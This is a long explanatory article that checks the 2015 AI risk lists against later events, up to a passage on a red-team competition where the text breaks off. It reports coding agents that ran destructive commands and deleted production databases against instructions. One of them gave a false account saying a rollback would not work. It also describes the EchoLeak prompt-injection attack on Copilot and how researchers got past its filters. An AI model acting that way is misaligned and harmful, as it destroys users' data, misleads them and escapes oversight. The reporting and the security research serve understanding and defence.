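# How the 2015 lists of AI risks fared against later events

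## The 2015 lists and how to score them

In 2015 Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz published a list of the dangers from artificial intelligence (AI) that they wanted their colleagues to work on. Dietterich, a professor at Oregon State University, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Horvitz, who ran Microsoft Research's main laboratory in Redmond, Washington, had been AAAI president from 2007 to 2009. Their list had five classes: software bugs, cyberattacks, systems that follow instructions in ways nobody wanted, badly managed handovers of control between people and machines, and effects on jobs and wealth. The five did not include the danger then in the headlines, that people might lose control of superintelligent machines, meaning AI systems far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.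 They described that risk as "very small and far in the future". The list can now be checked against eleven years of events.

### The warnings of 2014

Most of the alarm came from outside computer science. In *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligent machine would be hard to control and might take over the world to achieve its goals. That October Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind. He wanted an international regulatory framework for it, as Kedmey reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (2014). In December the physicist Stephen Hawking said full AI "could spell the end of the human race", because a machine that matched people would go on redesigning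 itself at an increasing rate while humans evolved slowly. News outlets around the world repeated the quotation, from the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2014).

AI researchers found this odd. In a 2015 video from Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Dietterich said that outsiders had spent years telling his field that its work was ridiculous and computers were stupid, and were now complaining that computers were getting too smart.

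AI researchers disagreed about the risks. Michael Littman of Brown University called a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy people "purely science fiction", as Polhemus reported in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* (2015). Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, took nearly the opposite view. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes the argument from his website that AI is likely to succeed, that success without constraints brings huge risks as well as huge benefits, and that people should therefore ask now how to improve the odds.

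### From three risks to five

Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) gave their first answer on 26 January 2015, during the AAAI's winter meeting in Austin, Texas, in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium. They began with the AI that people already used every day, in route planners, search engines and telephones. They then listed three risks: programming errors, cyberattacks and the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", named after the tale of the apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. They treated superintelligence as an example of the third risk, in which people fail to instruct a machine correctly. Doomsday scenarios, they wrote, belonged "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". Although the post's tone was reassuring, they also made a strict demand, that nobody should put AI in control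 of potentially dangerous systems without a high degree of assurance that it would behave safely.

Two days later the BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* (2015) reported Horvitz's view of the long-term prospect of losing control: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." His reason was that he expected people to be very proactive about how they put AI systems into use, which is a forecast about companies and governments at least as much as about machines. He acknowledged only one worry, that AI could threaten privacy by drawing ever deeper inferences from the data people leave behind, and neither of the two lists includes privacy.

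In March, Dietterich gave his own view while commenting on Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks. He welcomed the money and the attention, but told Stauth (*Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*, 2015) that the biggest risk was that the algorithms "may not always work". For example, a computer that beats people at chess can still make a wrong move. He again described machines that become self-aware and try to exterminate humanity as closer to fiction than to fact. The one malicious danger he called real and imminent was people using AI to attack other computer systems.

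The longer statement appeared that October. In it, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, named five classes of risk:

- **Bugs:** programming errors in AI software, and bad behaviour in situations that its designers did not foresee.
- **Cyberattacks:** criminals or other adversaries who tamper with an AI system, for instance through the data it learns from.
- **Sorcerer's Apprentice failures:** a system pursues what someone told it to do in a way that person did not want.
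- **Shared autonomy:** control of a task passes between a person and a machine, and the person taking over does not grasp the situation.
- **Socioeconomic effects:** automation alters who has work and who gets the wealth.

The January post had mentioned pilots who took over from an autopilot and crashed, but it didn't count this as a separate risk. The October list made it the fourth class. October also added the fifth class. The illustrations became less extreme too. The imaginary self-driving car told to hurry to the airport went 300 miles an hour in January and 125 in October.

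The authors replaced the sentence about science fiction with a statement that computer scientists must continue to investigate loss of control by any pathway, "even if we judge" the risks to be very small and remote. That wording doesn't strictly commit them to this judgement, but the rest of the article suggests they held it. They said the five classes mattered more, and they gave a reason from computational complexity theory to doubt that machines could improve themselves without limit. They still asked for "deeper study" of how superintelligence or anything else might lead to "even temporary losses of control". If the risk proved significant, they wanted safety practices to neutralise or reduce it.

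Neither text explains the change. It may have been more in tone than in belief, because in the video that accompanied the October article Dietterich still described the creature that escapes its maker as a Hollywood plot, far from anyone's daily experience of AI. The October wording is still the one that counts for scoring, because it is later and more careful. A critic who quotes only the January sentence is attacking a position that its authors had already stopped defending in print.

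### The other list of 2015

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), a second mainstream list, sets out research topics under two main headings, short-term and long-term. Daniel Dewey worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Max Tegmark is an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

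The short-term half has three parts. The first is the economic impact of AI, and the second is law and ethics, including privacy, autonomous weapons and liability for self-driving cars. The third is computer science, which the authors divide into four topics. Verification is about whether the engineers built the system right, and validity is about whether they built the right system. Security covers manipulation by outsiders, and control covers what people can do once a faulty system is already running.

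These line up closely with the October 2015 list. Verification covers most of what Dietterich and Horvitz called bugs, validity is an engineering term for what they called the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem, and short-term control deals largely with handovers between people and vehicles. But the lists were not independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Russell and colleagues thank both Dietterich and Horvitz for feedback on the draft.

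Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's list has headings for weapons and liability, while the October list has no class for either. They also thought it probable that attackers would use AI. Dietterich had named that danger in March, but he left it out of the October classes, which cover cyberattacks on AI systems and mention AI itself only as a defence. The long-term half of Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's list repeats the four computer science headings, verification, validity, security and control, for systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. This arrangement treats superintelligence as the same set of problems in a system that can do far more damage when one of them goes unsolved, rather than as a separate topic.

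They also argued that the chance of successfully building such systems need only be non-negligible to justify a modest investment in research, just as the chance of a fire justifies home insurance. Horvitz had made a similar argument after a panel on long-term AI futures that he convened as AAAI president and co-chaired in 2008–09. He said losing control would be harmful enough to make research worthwhile even for people who thought it unlikely. The panel's members were sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems and each step speeds up the next, but they still wanted more research on the behaviour of complex systems.

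The camps were closer than the headlines suggested. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence: An Open Letter* (2015) accompanied the research priorities, and nearly 7,000 people had signed it by the time it went to press. Russell, Dietterich and Horvitz are the first three names, in that order, and Musk, Hawking and Bostrom are further down. The Future of Life Institute had released the letter two weeks before the January post, so people on both sides of the argument over the "science fiction" sentence had just signed the same document. Both sides could sign because the letter asks only for research to make AI systems "do what we want them to do" and ranks no danger above any other. They still disagreed about how much of the effort should go to superintelligence, and how soon.

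One rough reference point for "how soon" comes from a text on Pressenza, which reports that most AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference where the letter first circulated guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060. A show of hands at a conference on the future of AI is a weak sample of the profession, but it suggests that for some of their colleagues "far in the future" meant several decades rather than centuries.

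### What the authors of 2015 had not seen

Dietterich and Horvitz described AI as Siri, Cortana, satellite navigation, machine translation and a few experimental cars. They wrote of "surprisingly little progress" towards general intelligence. Most of the evidence since then about the risks they listed comes from a different sort of system, and understanding it requires three ideas.

A **language model** is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of a word. A training program then slightly adjusts the weights to make the actual next fragment more likely. The usual penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the right fragment. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability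 of 0.01 gives 4.6. After an enormous number of these corrections, the network has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and much about how people reason in writing. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and do tasks instead of merely continuing a text. Nobody writes down the rules it ends up using. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that developers can generally trace what ordinary software does to particular code, settings or inputs, but cannot do this with these models (Asianet Newsable, *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Warns AI Is Becoming An 'Insider Risk'*, 2026). Some failures of a language model therefore can't be fixed the way a traditional bug can, by finding and correcting a line of code.

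An **agent** is a language model that takes actions. The model produces only text, so developers connect it to a program that offers tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company's mail system. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next request, and this loop can run for hundreds of steps without anyone watching. How much harm an agent can do depends heavily on which tools and passwords it has. Nadella advised companies to separate the intelligence a model supplies from the authority they grant it, and to keep the permissions outside the model. Dietterich and Horvitz made a similar point in 2015. They imagined an autonomous system with access to laboratory synthesisers, financial markets or weapons, and wrote that it "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

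**Reinforcement learning** is older than both, and Dietterich had done research on it himself. The system tries something and receives a score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the system to make whatever earned a high score more likely. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed the method in universities, and Exame's *Cortes de Trump em universidades ameaçam liderança dos EUA em IA* (2026) describes it as a foundation of training at Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. For a language model, the score may come from people's ratings of its answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. The training is only as good as the score. Russell and his co-authors repeat an example from his textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner asked to clean up as much dirt as possible does best by emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same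 dirt again. They suggested scoring the cleanliness of the floor instead. In 2015, nobody had yet trained a general-purpose system with reinforcement learning.

### Four tests

The lists give no probabilities or dates, so they can't be scored like a weather forecaster's predictions, by counting how often it rained on days given a 70% chance of rain. Worse, some of their predictions were nearly certain to come true. People in computing already knew in 2015 that AI software would have bugs and that criminals would attack it.

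A detailed prediction that comes true can be better evidence of expertise than a vague one. An event favours one expert over another by the ratio of the probabilities they would have given it beforehand. Suppose a well-informed expert and a careless one would both have put 99% on "some AI system will do harm through a software error by 2026". The ratio is 1, so when the error happens we learn nothing about which of them understood the subject. Suppose the well-informed expert had also described how the error would arise, and had put 40% on that where the careless one put 5%. If the error then arises that way, the ratio is 8.

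Hence four tests for each class: did the harm occur, at what scale, by the mechanism named, and did the proposed remedy work?

Occurrence is the easiest test to pass. A failure must happen in ordinary use to count, because one that researchers provoke in a laboratory shows only that it can happen. Scale distinguishes an isolated incident from a pattern. It covers how many people or organisations the harm reached, what it cost, how long it lasted and whether anyone could undo it. One well-documented accident proves occurrence but falls far short of showing that its class belonged among the five that mattered most.

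The test of mechanism is the most informative, because the mechanism is what the authors could easily have got wrong. On shared autonomy, Dietterich and Horvitz said that a person who has not been paying close attention will take over without understanding the situation and decide badly. That account fits a crash in which an inattentive driver grabs the wheel too late, but not one in which the car's camera mistakes a lorry for the sky and the driver never has time to act. Both crashes would appear in the same table of accidents involving driver assistance.

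The October article offers at least the outline of a remedy for every class of risk, from systems that monitor themselves to economic policies that share out the gains. A remedy can be judged a failure only if somebody tried it. If companies never installed it, or switched it off for convenience, that is evidence about the companies rather than the remedy. Combining the tests can also mislead. A warning that people heed in time produces little harm, so the most useful item in the list could look like a false alarm if it were scored only on occurrence and scale.

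### The ranking, and the trouble with hindsight

Dietterich and Horvitz ranked the risks they named, placing five near-term classes well above loss of control. All five items could prove correct and the ranking could still be wrong, because it also depends on risks outside the five. If an everyday harm has a probability of 1 and a size of 1, and a catastrophe has a probability of one in a hundred and a size of 1,000, the catastrophe's expected harm is ten times as large. Its probability could then accurately be called "very small", but that would be a poor reason to rank it last. These numbers are invented, and the order depends on them, which is why people who agree that each risk is real can still disagree about the order.

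This sum does not address one defence of the 2015 order. The article appealed to researchers about where to direct their work, and a grave danger may offer little to work on yet, so the order could reflect research priorities rather than the size of the dangers. However, the phrase "very small and far in the future" is plainly about the danger. The two parts of the list also overlap. The article called many of the stories about runaway superintelligence variations on the Sorcerer's Apprentice, so evidence about misread goals in today's systems bears on both the risk it ranked low and the one it ranked high.

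Hindsight bias is the tendency to see events as more foreseeable than they were once we know the outcome. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark give an example that invites this bias. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. People retell this story because Rutherford was wrong, and they rarely retell confident dismissals that proved right. The story therefore shows that an eminent expert can be badly mistaken, but not how often that happens. The sample of AI incidents is skewed in a similar way, because reporters write up the agent that did damage and ignore the thousands that did their job. Press reports are therefore good evidence of how agents fail but poor evidence of how often they do.

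Hindsight can also make a risk look smaller than it was. No AI system had ended civilisation by December 2026, but that does not confirm that the risk was very small. Most players of Russian roulette survive the first turn, even though the chance of death is one in six. Readers can also give old sentences meanings that their authors did not intend. The remark about an autonomous system with access to dangerous resources now reads like a description of AI agents, but one of its examples was "generalized task markets", a reference to Horvitz's earlier work on dividing tasks between people and computers.

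Horvitz's later record could lead readers to make the same mistake. He signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), which treats extinction from AI as a risk to take seriously. In June 2026, *Researchers warn advanced AI agents are quietly creating a knowledge gap* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported his warning of a "narrowing window" in which to understand AI. He might have been admitting that he was wrong in 2015, but he had seen eight more years of AI by the time he signed, and a judgement that was reasonable on the evidence of 2015 could have become untenable by 2023.

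## Software errors: coding agents that deleted company databases

The first risk on Dietterich and Horvitz's October 2015 list was ordinary programming errors, some of which had already killed people and caused large financial losses. They asked AI developers to test their software as carefully as engineers test autopilots and spacecraft. They added two difficulties particular to AI. It is hard to guarantee that a system built by machine learning will behave properly, and such a system also has to cope with "surprising or confusing inputs" that its designers did not foresee. They suggested a second process that continually checks the system's behavior against the designer's intentions and steps in or raises an alarm when something looks wrong.

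Two accidents with coding agents, which write and run software for their users, tested this. In both, an agent deleted a company's production database, the live one the business runs on. Programmers normally try changes on a separate copy, in a development or staging environment, where a mistake does little harm.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. In July 2025 he tried Replit, a service whose agent builds applications from instructions in plain English, and gave public updates as he went. Tom's Hardware reported that he complained of overwritten code and made-up data, but at the end of the eighth day he still liked bouncing ideas off the agent. On the ninth day he found that it had deleted the live database.

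Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a ban on changes. He had told the agent not to alter code without his permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). Fortune (2025), drawing on Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent ran destructive commands anyway and deleted the records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data manually. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covers database changes. The false answer could have done more harm than the deletion, because an owner who believed it might have given up on recoverable data.

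Nearly all of this is Lemkin's account, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and wrote that this should never be possible. Replit introduced automatic separation between development and production databases, improved its rollback system, and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. These changes suggest that the freeze was probably just a sentence in the agent's instructions, with no software to enforce it.

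### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the date. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane.

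The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment when it found login details that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The deletion required an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it in a single request to Railway, and nine seconds later the production database was gone, apparently along with its backups.

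Which instruction the agent broke is less clear than in the Replit case. One of its rules forbade guessing. Another forbade destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The wording of that second rule didn't cover deleting a Railway volume, which isn't a git command, but a careful employee would have seen that its purpose did. The rule's wording comes from the agent's output, although Crane says it is consistent with Cursor's documentation and his own project's rules.

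When a customer deleted something on Railway's website, the deletion took effect only after 48 hours, and the customer could cancel it during that time. The agent used Railway's API, the interface through which other programs send Railway commands, which had no such delay and didn't ask for confirmation. Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that the API checked the token and carried out the command, as it always had for customers' automated scripts.

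The two accounts disagree about whether the token's access could have been restricted. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so each gave its holder full control. Abdelwahab answered that customers could get tokens limited to one workspace, or to one project and even one environment within it, and that PocketOS had used the broadest type. He conceded that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. Crane was therefore wrong about environments, but he had a point about operations. None of the three types of token Abdelwahab described is limited to a particular kind of action, such as managing domains, which was the limit PocketOS needed.

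Crane published his post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when the best copy he had was three months old. That Saturday, car rental firms could not find the bookings of customers at their counters, and Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway then recovered everything. According to Abdelwahab, the backups had only looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. The lasting damage was therefore much smaller than Crane's post suggests. Both men had an interest in how the incident was described, since Crane had already contacted lawyers and Railway sells hosting to people who use agents. But they agree on the command, where the token came from, and that nobody requested the deletion.

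### What the "confessions" are worth

Both agents apologised when their users demanded an explanation. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. The PocketOS agent listed the principles it had violated and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane presented this reply as the agent "on the record, in writing".

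When an agent explains why it deleted a database, it produces text that is likely to follow what came before, in this case a disaster and an angry question. People in that position usually admit fault and offer a motive, so a model trained on human writing will tend to do the same, and its explanation isn't a record of its reasons. It can describe what happened fairly well because its earlier commands are normally still in its input, but it has no dependable way to look up the computation that led it to choose them. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised readers to treat the details with caution because some came from the chatbot. Replit's agent had already given reason for such caution when it confidently made a false statement about the rollback.

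The command log is much better evidence. It can show that the PocketOS agent used a particular token to delete a particular volume, but not whether the agent mistook the volume for a staging one or never took account of the difference.

### Ordinary bugs in an AI service

AI products also still have ordinary software bugs, which look quite different from these agents' mistakes. In August 2025, some Claude users complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three bugs in the software and servers that run the model, not to the model's weights.

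One was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Separately, a wrong setting on another group of servers made unsuitable words likely, and a few people who asked a question in English got some Thai in the middle of the answer.

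The remaining bug was harder to find. After the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, other software keeps the most likely fragments and picks one at random. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different fragments as most likely, and the most likely one was sometimes dropped from the list. Engineers had worked around one form of this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a worse bug. A shortcut for finding the most likely fragments sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

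Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. But once the engineers knew the causes, they could correct the routing, undo the bad setting and replace the shortcut with an exact calculation. This account comes from Anthropic, which wanted to convince customers that it never lowers quality to save computing power. Even so, it describes a familiar kind of repair, in which engineers find the faulty instruction, change it and check that the symptom has gone.

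### Whether "bug" is the right word

Nobody could repair the PocketOS agent by correcting a line of code. Railway's API worked as its engineers had written it. Crane blamed Cursor's safeguards but identified no faulty line in them. The mistake was the decision to delete a volume, which came from a neural network rather than from a line that someone had written. Anthropic can train later models to make such decisions less often, but it can't show that they will never happen again.

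There is a case for blaming the accident on bad engineering alone. A new employee with that token could have done the same damage, and few people would have blamed anything except the token, the missing confirmation step and the way the backups were tied to the volume. These were real design faults, and Railway has since changed some of them. However, they had been tolerable for years because the programs that called the API followed steps people had written. Hardly anyone would write a script that responds to a login problem by searching unrelated files for a password and deleting a disk. The agent chose those steps itself, and so an old weakness in Railway's design led to an accident.

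"Programming errors" is therefore a poor description of what went wrong, but the rest of Dietterich and Horvitz's paragraph describes it well. Mismatched login details are the kind of confusing input they had in mind, and the learned system responded badly to them. Their warning about autonomous systems with access to dangerous resources fits at least as well, although they placed it outside the five classes. The accident could also count as a Sorcerer's Apprentice failure, since the agent pursued a reasonable aim in a way nobody wanted. That depends on whether it misunderstood its task or was only wrong about what the volume contained, and it isn't clear from the log which was the case. Neither deletion looks like reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

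Software errors of this kind have clearly occurred, but the evidence that they cause large-scale harm is weaker. Both companies recovered their data, and none of the incidents described here was as serious as the deaths that Dietterich and Horvitz mentioned in connection with ordinary software. Crane listed other accidents involving Cursor, including a user's loss of a dissertation and an accident that cost $57,000, but he was collecting evidence against the company.

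A list like his can't show how often agents go wrong. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page records the Replit deletion as incident 1152, with five reports attached. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on examples of unintended actions by Claude, in tests and in the company's own work. Incident registers and collections of examples don't give a rate per use either. Anthropic could give percentages for its routing bug because it could tell which server had handled each request. To do the same for bad decisions, someone would have to judge whether each action was a mistake, and many mistakes look harmless until something breaks.

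### Proving software correct

Dietterich and Horvitz wanted AI developers to adopt the methods that made other critical software reliable, and they noted that advances in AI theorem proving were already helping. The strictest of these methods is formal verification. An engineer writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must or must not do, and then proves mathematically that the program meets it for every input the specification covers. Ordinary testing tries only some of those inputs. A small, trusted program called a proof checker examines each step.

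Verifying software used to take too much labour. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argued that AI would make verification much cheaper, because a faulty proof from a language model does no harm, since the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

Events soon supported him. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) described a joint project between Anthropic and the verification company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude turned the libraries' existing tests into specifications, then proved that 239 entry points, where outside data comes in, would not cause crashes under stated conditions. Some proofs failed at first because the code was faulty, so Claude patched the code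 and proved the new version. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, according to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report by РБК-Украина. Conventional testing had missed such faults for years. The guarantees cover only particular properties of single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, for one family of processors in a simulated version of Linux.

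Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind researchers and a team of AI agents had proved that the compiled encryption code in the messaging app Signal matches its specification. The agents wrote 5.3 million lines of proof just to connect the processor's instructions to the specification, and they flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to check.

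The remedy proposed in 2015 works for conventional software and is quickly getting cheaper, but it would not have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database. Railway's API met its specification, which was in effect "if the token is valid, run the command", so the deletion would have counted as correct behaviour in a proof. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that somebody has to write the specification before an AI system can prove anything, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use the program.

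The difficulty is worse for the language model itself. Engineers can define exactly what it means for a program to write outside its own memory, but nobody has an equally exact definition of "do not delete data that somebody needs" that covers every file, company and half-explained request an agent might meet. Proving that a computer ran a model correctly also doesn't show that the model was right. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a prototype, built by Anthropic and its collaborators, that produces a cryptographic proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. Such a proof could expose a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. In the PocketOS case, it would only have confirmed that the agent's request to delete the volume came from Claude Opus 4.6.

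Engineers can prove properties of the software around the model, for example that no single request can permanently destroy data within 48 hours, however badly the agent behaves.

### Watching the agent

The second process that Dietterich and Horvitz proposed would only have to recognise a dangerous action and stop it in time, which would not require a complete definition of good behaviour. Cursor advertised something similar. Its documentation, which Crane quotes, describes guardrails that can stop commands that might alter or destroy production systems. The guardrails did not stop this command, and it is unclear from Crane's account whether they were switched off or failed to recognise the danger.

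A monitor is also software, and it has bugs too. Cursor's Plan Mode is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. Crane reports that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how the product enforced this mode, after an agent deleted files and shut down programs that were running despite an explicit order to run nothing. Unlike the failure at PocketOS, this was an ordinary software bug. Requiring a person to approve each step doesn't fully solve the problem either, because people approve requests they haven't read.

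Developers of the most capable models also worry about relying on monitors that read what a model writes, including its reasoning before it acts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warned that such monitors may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies the internal workings of language models, has moved towards tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

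This matters less for accidents like the one at PocketOS than for a model that hides what it is doing. The agent's request to Railway contained the command "volumeDelete" in plain text. A simple filter between the agent and Railway, with the power to refuse requests, could have blocked it without any insight into the model's reasoning. The 2015 proposal is therefore still reasonable, but these two cases give it little support because nobody has shown that either had a working monitor of this kind.

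Replit and Railway mostly chose simpler protections. Replit kept its agent away from live data, and Railway made deletions reversible. Abdelwahab wrote that all deletions through the API now become final only after 48 hours. But when Subham asked Railway to restore a project (*Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*), the company replied that deletions from the command line or through the API were immediate and permanent, and that only the website offered the 48-hour window. The exchange is undated and may predate that change. If it came later, an agent with access to Railway's command line could still have erased an entire project at once.

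## Cyberattacks on AI systems: the 2025 data-leak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Cyberattacks, the next risk on the October 2015 list, cover cases where someone is trying to mislead an AI system, unlike the incidents at Replit and PocketOS in which coding agents deleted databases. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that AI algorithms are "as vulnerable as any other software" and also give attackers two new targets, the data a system learns from and the part of the system that encodes its preferences and trade-offs. They argued that people must be confident that AI can survive large-scale cyberattacks before it takes control of high-stakes decisions.

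The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw drew more attention to this risk than any other flaw in 2025. An attacker only had to send an email to exploit it, and it involved neither training data nor encoded preferences.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. An employee might ask it to summarise recent messages or find information about a project. Copilot then searches the emails and files that the employee is allowed to open, adds the relevant passages to a language model's input and returns the model's answer.

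In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found that an outsider could exploit this search. If Copilot picked up the outsider's email while answering an employee's question, instructions in the email could make Copilot gather confidential material and put it in the answer in a form that the employee's software would automatically send to the attacker. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. Copilot had a classifier to catch such instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a list of approved web addresses. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how Aim Labs got past all three.

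Aim Labs reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft said that no attacker had reached users' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

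Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The flaw was in a real product, but the phrase could suggest that criminals exploited it, and Reddy and Gujral's own timeline records no use by attackers. A victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image and could hardly have reported a theft, so the belief that no attacks occurred probably rests on what Microsoft could see in its own records.

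### Instructions and data in one stream

EchoLeak used **prompt injection**, an attack that hides instructions in material a language model reads so that the model follows them. Copilot's model receives Microsoft's instructions, the employee's question and the passages found by its search in a single stream of text. Training makes the model more likely to follow the right instructions, but nothing in its basic design guarantees that it will ignore instructions in a stranger's email.

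Databases once had a problem that looks similar. Websites send requests to a database in a language called SQL, and a visitor could sometimes type a command into a web form and have the database run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the website's command separately from the visitor's text, so the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will ever have an equally complete fix. He argues that developers are trying to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none.

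He prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". If he is right, the 2015 article understated the risk, because AI systems have the weaknesses of other software and also one that may never go away.

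Companies that sell these systems largely agree. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, wrote that indirect prompt injection isn't a technical problem that one solves and leaves behind. Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, called the risk inherent and divided its defences into two kinds. Probabilistic defences make an attack less likely to work. For example, Microsoft marks outside text with special characters and tells the model to ignore any instructions in it. Deterministic defences guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model writes, for example by blocking a route through which data could leave.

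Blocking one route of attack leaves others open, and researchers reported more flaws in Copilot during 2026. In June, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported one that needed a single click. In August, the security company Varonis disclosed another chain of flaws, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. On 3 December, the team that had found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, announced three more zero-click flaws. Microsoft had patched them between September and November, and Cato knew of no affected customers, but the researchers still complained of "too little progress", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

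Other companies have the same problem. OpenAI fixed a flaw that could make ChatGPT leak a user's email, but a researcher at the security company Radware then found a way around the fix. OpenAI blocked this workaround in December 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traced all four attacks to the same flaw.

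### How often the attacks work

A single flaw is weak evidence of how easily attackers succeed in general. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the best early evidence, a public competition held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The security company Gray Swan AI offered more than $170,000 in prizes to people who could make AI agents break their rules, for instance by revealing another patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 language models in 44 simulated settings, with imitation tools, so nobody was harmed.

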